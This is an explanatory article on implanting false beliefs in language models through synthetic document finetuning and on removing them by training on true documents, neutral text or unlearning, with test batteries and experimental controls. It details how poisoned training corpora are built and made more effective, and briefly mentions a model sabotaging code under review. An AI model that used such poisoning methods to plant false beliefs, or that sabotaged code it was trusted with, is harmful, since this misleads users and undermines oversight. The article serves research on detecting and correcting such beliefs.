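# Removing an implanted false belief from a language model by training on true documents

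## How false beliefs are implanted, and what counts as removing one

A language model acquires its knowledge of the world by learning to predict text, and further training can change what it knows. If the new text treats a falsehood as true, the model may acquire an implanted belief, meaning that it begins to assert the falsehood and rely on it. Corrective training is meant to undo this by training the model further on text that states the true fact.

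Models acquire some false beliefs by accident, because developers train them on web text and some of it is wrong. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The police had reported legal action against 183 people, of whom 24 faced charges over deliberately lit fires. Of the trained models' 36 answers about the fires, 15 included claims of arson arrests, mostly in reply to prompts that did not mention arson.

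Researchers also implant beliefs on purpose. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) list several reasons. A model with false beliefs about how to make a poison is less useful to someone who wants to make it, and a model with a chosen false belief about how people review its code may be easier to catch if it tries to sabotage that code. The same technique can also teach content that nobody regards as false. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) use it to teach models about the document that sets out how they should behave.

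Wang and colleagues use "belief" to mean that a model behaves consistently with a claim in a wide range of contexts. They leave open whether language models have beliefs in any deeper sense.

### Finetuning and adapters

A model's knowledge is stored in its weights, which are billions of numbers. Training adjusts them so that the model gives a higher probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. The main training is called pretraining, and finetuning continues the same process afterward on a smaller, chosen set of texts.

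Updating every weight of a large model is expensive, so researchers often train a low-rank adapter instead. They freeze each original weight matrix W and learn a correction to it, so that the model computes with

W + (α/r)·BA

where B has only r columns and A only r rows. The number r is the rank, and α sets how strongly the correction counts. Wang and colleagues mostly used r = 64 and α = 128 for the models whose weights they could download. For a square matrix with 8,192 rows, a rank of 64 means learning about one million numbers in place of 67 million.

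An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged, so if it has been kept as a separate file, deleting it restores the original model exactly. Corrective training matters when the adapter has been merged into the weights, or when the false documents were mixed with useful text and deleting the adapter would also remove what the model learned from that text.

### Synthetic document finetuning

The standard way to implant a belief is synthetic document finetuning (SDF), finetuning a model on many model-written documents that all presuppose the chosen claim. Wang and colleagues described the method in April 2025, building on earlier Anthropic work, and *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, October 2025) refined it. Among other false claims, both groups implanted the claim that cakes bake at 450°F (about 232°C), when the usual temperature is 350°F (about 177°C). This claim is the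 example used from here on.

1. The researchers start from a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true. It contains background, supporting reasons and consequences as well as the claim. They pair it with a description of the real world, which they use later to write test questions.
2. They reduce the false description to a list of key facts, for instance that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F.
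3. For each key fact, a language model brainstorms types of document in which the fact might naturally turn up, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks.
4. The model turns each type into specific ideas (for cakes, perhaps a handout for apprentice bakers) and then writes full documents, about 500 tokens long on average.
5. The model criticises and rewrites each document, chiefly to make it agree with the universe context. Wang and colleagues at first credited this step with a large gain. In June 2025 they reported a bug that had kept the universe context from the model writing the first drafts, and once they fixed it the gain was more modest.
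6. Slocum and colleagues put a short fixed tag in front of every document and mask it in the loss, so that the model reads the tag but training does not push it to produce the tag. They also add an equal number of ordinary web pages.
7. They finetune a chat model on the mixture, in their main runs 40,000 documents and 40,000 web pages, with the same next-token objective as in pretraining.

The tag and the web pages are meant to reduce a side effect. When Slocum and colleagues trained models on the synthetic documents alone, the models kept bringing up the implanted subject where it was irrelevant. A model with a false belief about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug when asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy. The tag lets the model learn the claim while associating the habit of mentioning it with the tag. Together, the tag and the web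 pages removed most of the problem and weakened the belief only slightly, though the finished models still mentioned the implanted subject somewhat more often than the original model did.

Besides the 450°F oven temperature, the cake claim as Slocum and colleagues define it has bakers using frozen butter and adding olive oil, vinegar, boiling water and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract to the batter. The training text also gives reasons. In a variant of the method that uses synthetic conversations, one training example attributes a cake's flavour to caramelisation triggered at 450°F, and cites a real baking textbook in support.

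Variety among the documents matters for a similar reason. Slocum and colleagues held the corpus at 40,000 documents and changed only the number of distinct prompts used to generate them. More variety made little difference to the models' answers to direct questions about the claim, but it greatly increased how far the claim spread into their reasoning about related things, such as a bakery's oven maintenance costs. The apparent authority of the people and institutions in the documents made no clear difference. Someone who tests a correction only with direct questions is therefore checking the part of the belief that needed the least varied text to implant.

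### Four classes of plausibility

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims and sorted them into classes by how believable each was to the model beforehand. Two of the classes depend on the knowledge cutoff, the date when the model's original training text ends. Slocum and colleagues added the "subtle" class to the three that Wang and colleagues had used.

| Class | Example of a false claim | What the original model has to set against it |
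|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing about the event itself |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Some reports of the true event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that conflicts with the claim on inspection |
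| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law; cakes bake at 450°F | Basic knowledge that plainly contradicts it |

The claim includes the frozen butter and the vinegar as well as the oven temperature, so putting it in the same class as a false law of gravity is less harsh than it may seem.

Removing a false belief is a different task when the belief concerns an event after the model's training cutoff. A model trained to say 450°F originally had the true belief, 350°F, which correction can in principle restore. A model trained to believe that Indonesia withdrew its BRICS application has no earlier true belief to restore. Perfectly undoing the implantation would leave it with no knowledge of the event, so corrective training has to teach the truth for the first time. That training may also have to work against the model's original leanings. Slocum and colleagues chose newsworthy true events,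 such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria. These tended to be surprising, and the model often treated the false version as more likely even before implantation.

For the most egregiously false claims, there are signs that the old knowledge survives implantation. Slocum and colleagues describe a model that used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text asserting it. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, produced lengthy reasoning on the cake question that included 350°F as common advice, but still answered 450°F. It seems reasonable to expect that corrective text would draw on that knowledge in such models. This is an inference, because Slocum and colleagues measured how well each class of claim can be implanted, and ease of removal could follow a different order.

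The classes also roughly divide a continuous range. The log probability that the original model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions accounted for close to 60% of the variation between claims on most of the researchers' measures of belief. Anyone planning a correction can measure this log probability too, provided a copy of the original model still exists.

### Three standards of removal

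Corrective training works the same way as implantation, and nothing in the process marks the new text as true. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), a study of the side effects of training on false facts, makes the more general point that an update contradicting a model's existing beliefs is indistinguishable to the model from a false fact, even if the update is true. Training on accurate documents therefore doesn't guarantee any particular outcome. Researchers have to decide which outcome would count as removal, and there are at least three candidates.

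The weakest standard for removal, which may be called retraction, requires only that the model stop asserting the falsehood. A model that was taught to bake cakes at 450°F would pass if it now said 350°F, but also if it said 400°F or declined to answer. If the false belief is about an event after the model's training cutoff, the model only has to go back to not knowing what happened.

Restoration also requires the model to assert the truth and use it. The model says 350°F, and when a user asks for smart oven code or safety rules for a commercial bakery, it writes them for ovens that run at 350°F. This is close to how Slocum and colleagues test implanted beliefs, except that the tests here check for the true claim.

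Equivalence is the strictest standard. It requires the corrected model to be indistinguishable from a twin that never saw the false documents. The twin should be finetuned too, rather than being the untouched original, because any finetuning changes a model in ways that have nothing to do with falsehood. When Tian and Rizoiu trained a nine-billion-parameter model on false statements about capital cities, its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell 4.39 percentage points below the original's. The score was only 0.31 points below that of a twin trained on matching true statements, so nearly all the damage came from the extra training itself.

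The proper comparison starts with an implanted origin, which is a model trained on the false text, and a clean origin, which is a model trained on the same amount of matching true text. Both then receive identical corrective training. A residue is any difference caused by the false text that remains after the implanted model gives the right direct answer. Two clean models will not agree perfectly either if they were trained with different random seeds. Tian and Rizoiu trained a second clean model to measure this disagreement. Equivalence can therefore only mean that the corrected model differs from a clean model by no more than clean models differ from one another.

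Suppose someone trains the cake model on a few thousand short sentences stating that cakes bake at 350°F, and it then answers 350°F every time it is asked for the temperature. The model has met the standard of retraction, but it could still fail equivalence by making errors that a clean twin would not. It may still recommend that bakers use frozen butter, because the sentences didn't cover butter. It may also write a bakery budget that assumes equipment worn down by running at 450°F, because the sentences didn't cover oven maintenance.

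The difference could also lie inside the model, even if all its answers are correct. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a measure of how strongly a model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading a text, signal that a statement is false. For the original model, the measure averaged 0.534 on false facts and 0.007 on true ones. For models that had each undergone SDF on a single false fact, it was 0.006 on that fact and still 0.324 on the false facts implanted in the other models. Corrective training might teach the cake model to answer 350°F while the signal for "cakes bake at 450°F" stayed near zero, whereas a clean twin should show a strong signal. None of the measured models had received corrective training, so the results show what correction would have to restore but not whether it does.

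Another internal trace comes from an SDF cake model built on Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran unrelated web text through the finetuned model and its original, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. When they translated the average difference on the first few tokens into words, the top result was "culinary." When they asked the model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist and added a multiple of the difference to its activations, it gave a method for baking a cake. This model, too, had not been corrected. They also found that mixing ordinary pretraining text into the finetuning data mostly removes such traces. A twin trained on thousands of accurate documents about baking would probably carry a culinary trace as well. The trace would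 distinguish a corrected cake model from its untouched original, but it may not count as a residue of the false belief if the twin has it too.

Some differences may have nothing to do with cakes. *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a LessWrong post, reports that SDF on false facts made true and false statements in general harder to separate with a simple linear classifier on the model's activations. If that effect persists after corrective training, a model could get every fact about baking right and still differ from its twin on subjects that neither set of documents covered.

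Restoration looks like the sensible minimum for most uses, with equivalence as the standard for anyone who needs to claim that the belief is gone. For a recipe assistant, a slight remaining difference in the activations is probably harmless. But every list of behavioural tests is finite, and a difference that today's tests miss may change behaviour under an untried prompt or after more training. Wang and colleagues raise a related worry about unlearning, the attempt to make a model forget chosen data. Earlier work found that many unlearning methods leave the information in the weights, where a little further finetuning can bring it out. A corrected model might keep its old falsehood in the same way.

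### What the direct experiments cover

The closest direct experiments on correction do not use SDF. Tian and Rizoiu implanted false capitals with short template sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and corrected them with the matching true sentences. Their main analysis used one small Qwen model, in three runs with eleven capitals each. The corrected models preferred the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons. But they did no better than chance in a card game that requires knowing the capital, while models that had the same corrective training but had never been taught the false capitals played well. By the standards above, the correction achieved retraction but not restoration.

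SDF implants each claim with thousands of varied documents, usually in much larger models. Slocum and colleagues worked mostly with a 70-billion-parameter model. They also tested model families ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that larger models held the implanted claims at least as firmly as smaller ones. Few experiments have tried to reverse such beliefs. In a student project, *Targeted Insertion, Untargeted Reversal*, Le-Cascarino inserted a belief by SDF, then trained the model in the opposite direction, and tracked both phases with a set of multiple-choice questions.

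It is unclear whether a false belief is harder to correct when it is implanted through documents rather than template sentences. Documents supply reasons and consequences that a plain corrective sentence leaves in place, which would make a false belief about cake harder to remove than a false capital. But Tian and Rizoiu saw performance in the card game collapse when they had replaced the true capitals with false ones arranged in a cycle, so that each country received another country's capital. When they instead added the false sentences alongside the true ones, most of the game performance survived correction. A false claim about oven temperature disrupts far less than the cycle did, so correcting it may do less damage.

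## Measuring the belief before and after correction

Researchers need to test the model both before and after corrective training to measure what the training changed. A model that holds the cake claim may answer 450°F to most direct questions and still spot the error when a user asks what is wrong with a 450°F recipe. If researchers asked the recipe question only after correction, they would credit the correction with an ability the model already had.

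### A battery of tests

Slocum and colleagues built a set of tests to measure how deeply a false belief had been implanted, and these tests also suit measurement before and after correction. Some are direct probes, which are questions about the affected fact itself, and several of these come from an earlier study by Wang and colleagues. Others are indirect tests, which are tasks that don't ask for the fact but whose outcome depends on it. For written answers, another language model compares each response with descriptions of the false world and the real one, and labels it by which it fits. The score is the share of responses that fit the false world, excluding unclear ones.

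The table shows what each test asks of the cake model, and how well SDF beliefs in general stood up to it.

| Test | What the cake model has to do | How SDF beliefs held |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | Say how hot the oven should be | Firmly for most claims, less so for some egregious ones |
| Multiple choice | Choose between 350°F and 450°F | Much as on open questions |
| Context comparison | Read full descriptions of both worlds and decide which is more likely to be real | Poorly for egregious claims |
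| Downstream task | Write code for a smart oven | Firmly, except for egregious claims |
| Causal implication | Advise on heat safety in a commercial bakery | The false claim shaped the advice |
| Fermi estimate (a back-of-the-envelope calculation) | Estimate a bakery's maintenance budget | The false claim shaped the estimates, even several steps away |
| Warning | Answer after a message that its recent finetuning was on something false | Only slightly less firmly than without the warning |
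| Self-critique | Find what is false in a text that recommends 450°F | Firmly, except for the least plausible claims |
| Debate | Hold its position for four turns against a model that argues for 350°F | Firmly for most classes |

Belief in subtle falsehoods and in false events from before the cutoff therefore starts high on nearly every test, and correction has to reduce it a lot. Other kinds of pressure made little difference. The models gave the same false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the training documents were in English. Extra reasoning barely helped either. When Slocum and colleagues had Qwen3-32B think for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering questions on six claims, it changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases.

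Before correction, models believe egregious claims less strongly and less consistently. One such claim is that programmers commonly write an "ignore below" comment to make code reviewers skip a section. After training on 40,000 documents, the model sided with this claim in 80% of its clear answers to open questions. When the researchers showed models their own false answers and asked what was wrong with those answers, belief in egregious claims fell substantially. So if the cake model rejects a 450°F recipe after correction, that is weak evidence that the correction worked.

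For events after the cutoff, the target is the untouched model's level of belief, which is above zero because that model already favoured many of the false versions. The untouched model also declined to answer about half of the open questions on these events, compared with a fifth for the finetuned model, and the scores exclude these refusals.

Both indirect tests and tests that apply pressure are needed. A model that only had the false claim in its system prompt (the instructions placed before a conversation) also used the claim in code and estimates, but often gave it up in debate. A model told to pretend the claim was true scored well on open questions and multiple choice, but poorly once the researchers told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. Direct questions alone would not have distinguished either model from one with an implanted belief.

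### Adapting the tests to a corrected model

Some of these tests need changes to be useful after correction. The warning tells the model that it was just finetuned on something false, but a corrected model was last finetuned on the truth, so if it heeds the warning it might go back to 450°F. In the debate, an opponent who argues for 350°F will not challenge a model that already agrees. It seems sensible to use two opponents, one arguing for 350°F and the other for 450°F. The clean twin should face the same opponents, because a persuasive one may talk a clean model out of a true fact too.

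The test prompt must also not give away the answer, because the result would then mostly reflect how readily the model follows its prompt. When Slocum and colleagues gave an SDF model a web search result that described the real world in detail, its belief in the false claim dropped sharply. But for most classes of claim, a search result describing the false world moved the original model about as far toward the false claim. When Tian and Rizoiu explained the correct legal categories in the prompt, none of the 12 answers from their models trained on false bushfire posts claimed that police had arrested people for arson.

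Scoring can also mislead, because the battery discards ambiguous responses. Suppose that before correction, 70 of 100 answers fit the false world, 10 fit the real one and 20 are ambiguous, and that after correction the counts are 5, 15 and 80. The share of clear answers that fit the real world rises from 12.5% to 75%, but only 15 of the 100 answers fit it after correction.

The judging rules also differ between tests. On causal implications, an answer counts as true if it leaves out the false details and is consistent with the real world, but on downstream tasks a generic answer counts as ambiguous. A corrected model that had learned to avoid the subject of oven temperature could therefore get a perfect score on the causal questions.

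Tian and Rizoiu sort written answers into six categories: true, false as implanted, self-contradictory, declined, other, and invalid. Two people who did not know which training each model had received assigned the same category to 656 of 660 answers about capitals. Reporting all six counts would show whether a model has only retracted the falsehood or also states the truth.

### What a single direct probe misses

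A direct probe tests only the detail in its question, however carefully researchers score it. Of the 15 answers in which the bushfire models claimed arson arrests, seven gave the figure of 183 from the posts. Others gave 13, 18 or 133. A search for "183" would have missed more than half of the answers that repeated the false story.

The result can also depend on the wording of the prompt. Tian and Rizoiu trained Llama-3.1-8B on 128 false statements about each of 12 capitals and then asked it for the city. The model gave one false capital out of 12 when they counted only answers that consisted of the city's name, and six when they also counted full sentences. When they asked for a factual sentence instead, it gave 11. Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on the same 12 false capitals, gave 11 of them when asked for the city, but gave all 12 true capitals when asked for a sentence. With the wrong prompt,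 either model could have looked corrected before any correction.

A direct probe can also exaggerate a belief's influence. After training on 1,000 false statements per capital, eight models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct comparisons. In the card game, a fixed rule uses the model's yes-or-no answers to pick one of eight cities. The rule picked the false capital in only 2.7% to 21.3% of games, which was 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with clean twins. A correction that lowered the direct score from 100% to zero would have had a much smaller effect to remove in the game.

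### The margin

A direct comparison between two answers has only two outcomes, and a model's preference can move a long way without changing the outcome. The margin records how far it has moved. For a prompt q with true answer t and false answer f,

m = (1/|t|) · log P(t | q) − (1/|f|) · log P(f | q)

where P is the probability the model gives to an answer after the prompt, and |t| and |f| are the answers' lengths in tokens. Dividing by length keeps a long name from losing merely because it has more tokens. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat per token. A margin of m means that the true answer is e^m times as probable as the false one, per token, so a positive margin favours the truth.

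In October 2026 Tian and Rizoiu reported training Qwen2.5-0.5B on 500 false statements for each of 11 capitals, alongside 465 true ones, in three runs with different sets of countries. In 15 of the 33 cases the model still preferred the true capital and so passed the direct probe, but the margin in those cases had fallen from 18.4 to 0.15. Per token, the true capital had gone from almost 100 million times as probable as the false one to 1.16 times as probable. (They subtract in the opposite order, so they report the margins as −18.4 and −0.15.)

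In the 18 cases that failed, the margin fell from 16.4 to −0.30. The probe passed one group and failed the other, though their final margins differed by less than half a nat. After subtracting the usual disagreement between clean models, the rate at which true choices became false in the card game was 6.1 percentage points for the countries that passed and 6.6 for those that failed. Both estimates are uncertain by several points, but they give no sign that passing the probe protected the decisions.

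Measuring the margin doesn't replace testing decisions either, because the correlation between a country's margin and the change in its game results ranged from −0.63 to +0.77 across runs and settings. The margin is useful for detecting a weakened preference that a pass would hide, including after correction. In the experiment that added false sentences beside the true ones, corrected models preferred the true capital in 98.8% of comparisons, whether they came from the implanted or the clean origin. Yet the median margin in each run was between 4.5 and 5.1 for the implanted origin, and between 12.9 and 16.8 for the clean one.

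A positive margin does not guarantee a true answer. Tian and Rizoiu compared the scores with what three models wrote, using one training run per model. Llama asserted a false capital 17 times, and in ten of those cases the true capital had the higher score. This mismatch also occurred five times with Gemma and once with Qwen. No model wrote the true capital when the false one scored higher. A likely reason is that the score compares two fixed answers, while a model writing freely chooses one token at a time and may begin with words that neither answer contains. With so few runs, the one-way pattern may not hold elsewhere, but it is a good reason to read what a corrected model writes even when every margin is positive.

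### Four arms and a contrast

Scores from before and after correction do not alone show what caused a change, because any extra training can do damage. To separate that damage from the effect of the true text, Tian and Rizoiu used background replay, an equal amount of further training on text that mentions neither the true claim nor the false one. They trained one copy of the implanted origin on the true text and another on the replay text, and did the same with the clean origin.

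Here is how the four arms might come out on an indirect test. The scores are invented percentages of correct decisions.

| | After correction | After replay |
|---|---|---|
| Implanted origin | 60 | 80 |
| Clean origin | 85 | 88 |

The contrast compares what correction does to the two origins:

Δ = (implanted corrected − implanted replayed) − (clean corrected − clean replayed)

With these numbers, Δ = (60 − 80) − (85 − 88) = −20 + 3 = −17. Relative to replay, correction lowers the implanted model's score by 20 points and the clean model's by 3, so 17 points of the implanted model's drop depend on its history. The sign of Δ means different things on different tests. On a direct probe, Δ should be large and positive if correction works, because the implanted model's score can rise a lot and the clean model's can hardly rise at all. In the card game, Δ was negative in all three runs of the experiment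 that replaced the true capitals.

Leaving out any one arm invites a particular mistake.

| Missing arm | Scores left | Tempting but wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Implanted, corrected | 80, 85, 88 | Correction is safe, because it costs a clean model only 3 points |
| Implanted, replayed | 60, 85, 88 | Correction caused the whole 25-point gap between the corrected models, though 8 points of it appear under replay as well |
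| Clean, corrected | 60, 80, 88 | The false belief accounts for all 20 points that correction costs, though a clean model loses 3 too |
| Clean, replayed | 60, 80, 85 | Correction does a clean model no harm, because 85 looks healthy |

With these scores, leaving out a clean arm causes an error of only 3 points, but other scores could make the error much larger. If the clean model had scored 68 after correction, it would also have lost 20 points. The contrast would then be zero, and the false belief would have nothing to do with the loss. If the clean model had scored 70 after replay, correction would have raised its score by 15 points, and the contrast would be −35.

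In another of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, a corrected Llama model gave invalid responses to all 768 prompts in a task that asked it to choose between A and B. A Llama model that had seen only true statements also failed on all 768 prompts, by repeating a passage from its background training text, even though it named all 12 capitals correctly. Without this comparison, it would have been easy to blame the corrected model's failure on the false capitals.

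Before starting their main correction study, the researchers required clean models to reach 90% on the direct probe and 80% in the card game. They tried three models on three subjects: capitals, atomic numbers and US postal abbreviations. Six of the nine combinations failed the game requirement. Of the remaining three, only Qwen2.5-1.5B with capitals kept its clean models above 80% throughout, so the main analysis covers only one small model and one kind of fact.

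A contrast of zero would not show that the belief was gone. Suppose the implanted model scored 75 after correction and 78 after replay, while the clean model scored 85 and 88. Correction would lower both models' scores by 3 points relative to replay, so Δ would be zero, but the corrected models would still be 10 points apart. Whether the corrected models are equivalent depends on that gap, so researchers need to report it alongside the contrast.

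Using this design with SDF requires a clean twin trained on an equal number of documents about cakes baked at 350°F. This looks practical, since Slocum and colleagues used their usual pipeline to write documents for 20 true facts, and generating 40,000 documents cost them about $80 per claim. The LessWrong post *What happens when you train models on false facts* uses a looser control. It also finetunes models on three datasets of differing truthfulness, with 80,000 examples from each, and only roughly matches the amount of text in the synthetic documents. Controls like these help to show the general effects of finetuning, but not the effects of the thousands of baking documents that a corrected cake model was also trained on.

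Each arm also needs several training runs. The main correction study had 825 games per arm, but they came from only three trained models, with 275 games each, so the number of independent results is closer to three than to 825. An SDF study would also need several claims from each class, because claims differ widely in how firmly a model holds them at the start.

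## Choosing what to train on: true documents, neutral text, or unlearning the false documents

The surest ways to remove an implanted belief require no further training. If the LoRA adapter that implanted it is still separate from the model's weights, deleting the adapter is enough. If the adapter has been merged but its file is still available, subtracting (α/r)·BA from each matrix it changed recovers the original model up to rounding error, provided the merged model hasn't been trained since. Anyone who saved a copy of the model before implantation can also restore that copy.

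Deleting the adapter also undoes side effects that nobody has thought to test for. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) found that SDF can make a model treat fictional things as real even when the documents never mention them. The original Qwen3-14B gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, a 3% chance of being real. After SDF meant to instil a hidden behaviour, the figure was 53%, and for Harry Potter it rose from 1% to 55%. Deleting the adapter would reverse those errors, but there is no obvious reason why training on documents about the correct oven temperature would.

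Returning to an old checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) also erases anything useful the model has learned since. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught small models two sets of invented facts in the same training run, one to remove and one to keep. Returning to the old checkpoint erased both. The checkpoint's loss on the facts to keep was 6.6, against 2.4 for a model that had learned only those facts.

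If restoring the model from before the false belief was implanted is impossible or impractical, a practitioner has to train the current model further. They can use neutral text, true documents, or the false documents with the training objective reversed.

### Neutral text

Background replay is the least demanding choice because it doesn't require knowing what the model wrongly believes. The hope is that the belief will fade if nothing reinforces it.

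Tian and Rizoiu tested this on the models that had learned false capitals alongside the true ones. Before replay, the models began their answers with the false city on 121 of 165 prompts. The researchers then trained them for 2,048 updates, about 2.1 million tokens, on 120 geography statements that left out the affected countries. The count rose to 146, with an increase in all three runs.

Earlier experiments with one run per model gave similar results. After replay on four times as many tokens as the implantation had used, Qwen2.5-1.5B still gave the false capital on 13 of 24 direct prompts, and SmolLM2-1.7B did so on 12. Replay also caused some new false answers when the researchers asked for a sentence about each capital. All 12 descriptions were true before replay, but some were false afterward.

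These models were trained repeatedly on a small set of texts, which could have affected the results, so Tian and Rizoiu also trained one Llama-3.1-8B model and one Gemma-2-9B model on fresh background text. After 128,000 tokens, both models were better at predicting unseen text. But when asked for a factual sentence about each of the 12 countries' capitals, Llama gave the false capital for 11 countries and Gemma for all 12.

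A false detail can fade during training without the truth replacing it. In the bushfire study, the number of replies that gave the posts' figure of 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3 as training went on. Most of the replies that had given 183 changed to 133, a figure that models trained only on neutral text also often gave. No final model gave the true figure of 24.

Training on much more neutral text may remove more of an implanted belief. In *Revisiting the Past*, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. In one experiment, they tested the model right after this training on a sample of the authors, and about 95% of its answers matched the invented facts. In another, they followed the same training with about 20 million tokens of ordinary web text, and 52% of the answers matched on a larger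 sample. A model that had never seen those authors scored 17%, so the web text had removed perhaps half of what the model had learned. But it also removed facts the model was supposed to keep. Accuracy on the authors it was meant to remember was 98% in the first experiment and 66% in the second. The invented facts also didn't replace anything the model already believed, so the result may not carry over to a claim like the one about the cake.

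Neutral text is also hard to define for a common subject, because a large sample of web pages will include some recipes that give 350°F, and these would count as corrective text. They may not be enough to remove the belief, however, since the web pages that Slocum and colleagues mixed into their implantation data did little to weaken it.

### True text

Training on the true facts changes direct answers quickly. In the experiment where replay had raised the number of false answers, Tian and Rizoiu gave another copy of each implanted model the same amount of training on true sentences about the affected countries. They made 165 comparisons between the true and false capitals, using five wordings for each of 11 countries in three runs.

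| Updates | True capital preferred after correction | True capital preferred after replay |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 165 of 165 | 9 of 165 |
| 2,048 | 163 of 165 | 14 of 165 |

Correction also restored the preference for the true capital when the false sentences had replaced the true ones, but it did not restore the decisions in the card game.

These figures come from comparing two fixed answers, and a model can rank the true one higher without writing it. On two open-question wordings, clean models in the same study ranked the true capital higher in 64 of 66 comparisons, but only 15 of the 66 answers they wrote began with that capital, and 39 began with a statement about another country.

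The Llama and Gemma experiments examined written answers and tested whether the correction lasted. After 128,000 tokens of corrective training, each model wrote a true sentence about each of the 12 capitals. The researchers then trained both models for another 512,000 tokens on text that didn't mention the affected countries. Afterward, neither model gave a false capital on 48 factual prompts per model.

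So training on neutral text preserved the corrected answers, just as it had preserved the false ones. This is encouraging for a developer who plans to train a model further after correcting it, but the evidence is a single run of each model with the same 12 facts. The experiment also didn't test later text that repeated the falsehood.

All these corrections targeted beliefs implanted with short sentences. SDF usually uses about 20 million tokens of varied documents for a single claim, whereas the Llama and Gemma models learned all 12 false capitals from a corpus of 512,000 tokens that was mostly about other things. Training on true text would very likely make an SDF model's direct answers more accurate too, but it's much less certain that it would do so as fast.

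### Why a competing answer works when silence does not

The training objective accounts for most of the difference. At each position in a text, a model computes a score z for every token it might produce next, and converts the scores into probabilities p that sum to one. If the training text continues with token t, the loss is −log p(t), and its derivative with respect to the score of any token v is

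∂L/∂z(v) = p(v) − 1 if v = t, and p(v) otherwise.

Training moves each score in the direction opposite to its derivative. If the implanted model gives 450 a probability of 0.90 after "Bake the cake at", 350 a probability of 0.06, and everything else 0.04 (treating each number as one token), a true sentence pushes the score of 350 up with a strength of 0.94 and the score of 450 down with a strength of 0.90. The false answer becomes less likely even though the text never mentions it, because the probabilities must sum to 1. As the probability of 350 approaches 1, both pushes shrink toward zero, so the scores gradually stop changing.

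Neutral text never requires the model to predict an oven temperature, so the loss has no term for those two scores. Training on it can still change them, because the model uses the same weights in many contexts, but nothing steers the change toward 350.

This may also explain why replay made matters worse for the capitals. The replay text was geography statements, which could have made the models more likely to answer any geography question with a short statement of fact. For the affected countries, the statement the models had learned most recently was false. Tian and Rizoiu did not test this explanation.

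The same reasoning suggests caution about text that denies the falsehood, including the original false documents with warnings added. A document that repeats "450°F" and calls it a myth still trains the model to produce 450 after words about baking. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found in *Negation Neglect* that models finetuned on documents that flag a claim as false come to believe the claim. One set of documents said that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and repeatedly warned that the story was untrue. Across several invented claims, training Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on such documents raised its average rate of belief from 2.5% to 88.6%, according to the paper's abstract. Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, reports the same effect with documents marked as fiction.

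Supplying the true answer reduced belief more than a warning alone. When the documents also named the real winner, Noah Lyles, or gave the equivalent correction for other claims, average belief was 39.9%, still far above 2.5%, according to a news article on the study, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*. These experiments measured how models acquire a belief they didn't already hold, but they are a good reason to write corrective documents about 350°F without repeating the 450°F claim.

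### How RESTOR tests unlearning

Unlearning trains the model to predict the false documents less well. If this works, the practitioner doesn't need to write any true text. The main test of whether unlearning restores the model's true beliefs is the benchmark in *RESTOR* (Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues, 2024), which has the same lead author as *Revisiting the Past*.

1. The researchers start with a clean model, Llama-3 8B, and 1,051 facts about 50 people, such as their occupations and places of birth. The clean model gets about 66% of them right.
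2. They change many of the facts to plausible wrong ones. GPT-4 then writes 3,000 passages, each stating five wrong facts about one person, so that each wrong fact appears about 60 times. In some versions the passages also contain true facts about unrelated things, such as who designed the Sydney Opera House. A setting k, from 0 to 5, controls how many: there are 5k of them per passage.
3. They train the clean model on these passages through an adapter, which produces the corrupted model.
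4. They apply an unlearning algorithm to the corrupted model. It receives the false passages and some general web text, but no true facts about the 50 people.
5. They ask about the facts again, three times each. GPT-3.5 judges the answers, and the model gets credit if most of them are acceptable.

The comparison with the clean model tests whether the model has been restored. Most earlier benchmarks checked only whether a model had forgotten the target and could still do other things.

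The passages resemble SDF documents more than the template sentences about capitals do, because a language model wrote them and they vary. But they are much shorter, averaging 46 to 326 tokens, and they list separate wrong facts, whereas SDF documents build up one false world with reasons and consequences.

### Three unlearning objectives

Rezaei and colleagues compared three unlearning algorithms, each of which also includes ordinary next-token training on web text to keep the model fluent. Let x₁ to x_T be the tokens of a false passage, P_θ the model during unlearning, and P_c a frozen copy of the corrupted model.

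Gradient ascent reverses normal training. It minimises the average log probability of the false passage:

(1/T) · Σ log P_θ(xᵢ | earlier tokens)

This quantity has no lower limit, so the algorithm never finishes. In normal training, the push on the right answer's score fades as that answer's probability nears one. Here, the push on the false answer's score has strength 1 − p, where p is the false answer's probability, so it is strongest for false answers the model is already unlikely to give.

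The second method uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. At every position in the false passage, it maximises the divergence between the current model's predictions and the corrupted model's:

(1/T) · Σ KL(P_θ ‖ P_c)

Any prediction that differs enough from the corrupted model's satisfies this objective, true or false. The method also pushes the model away from the corrupted model's harmless, correct predictions.

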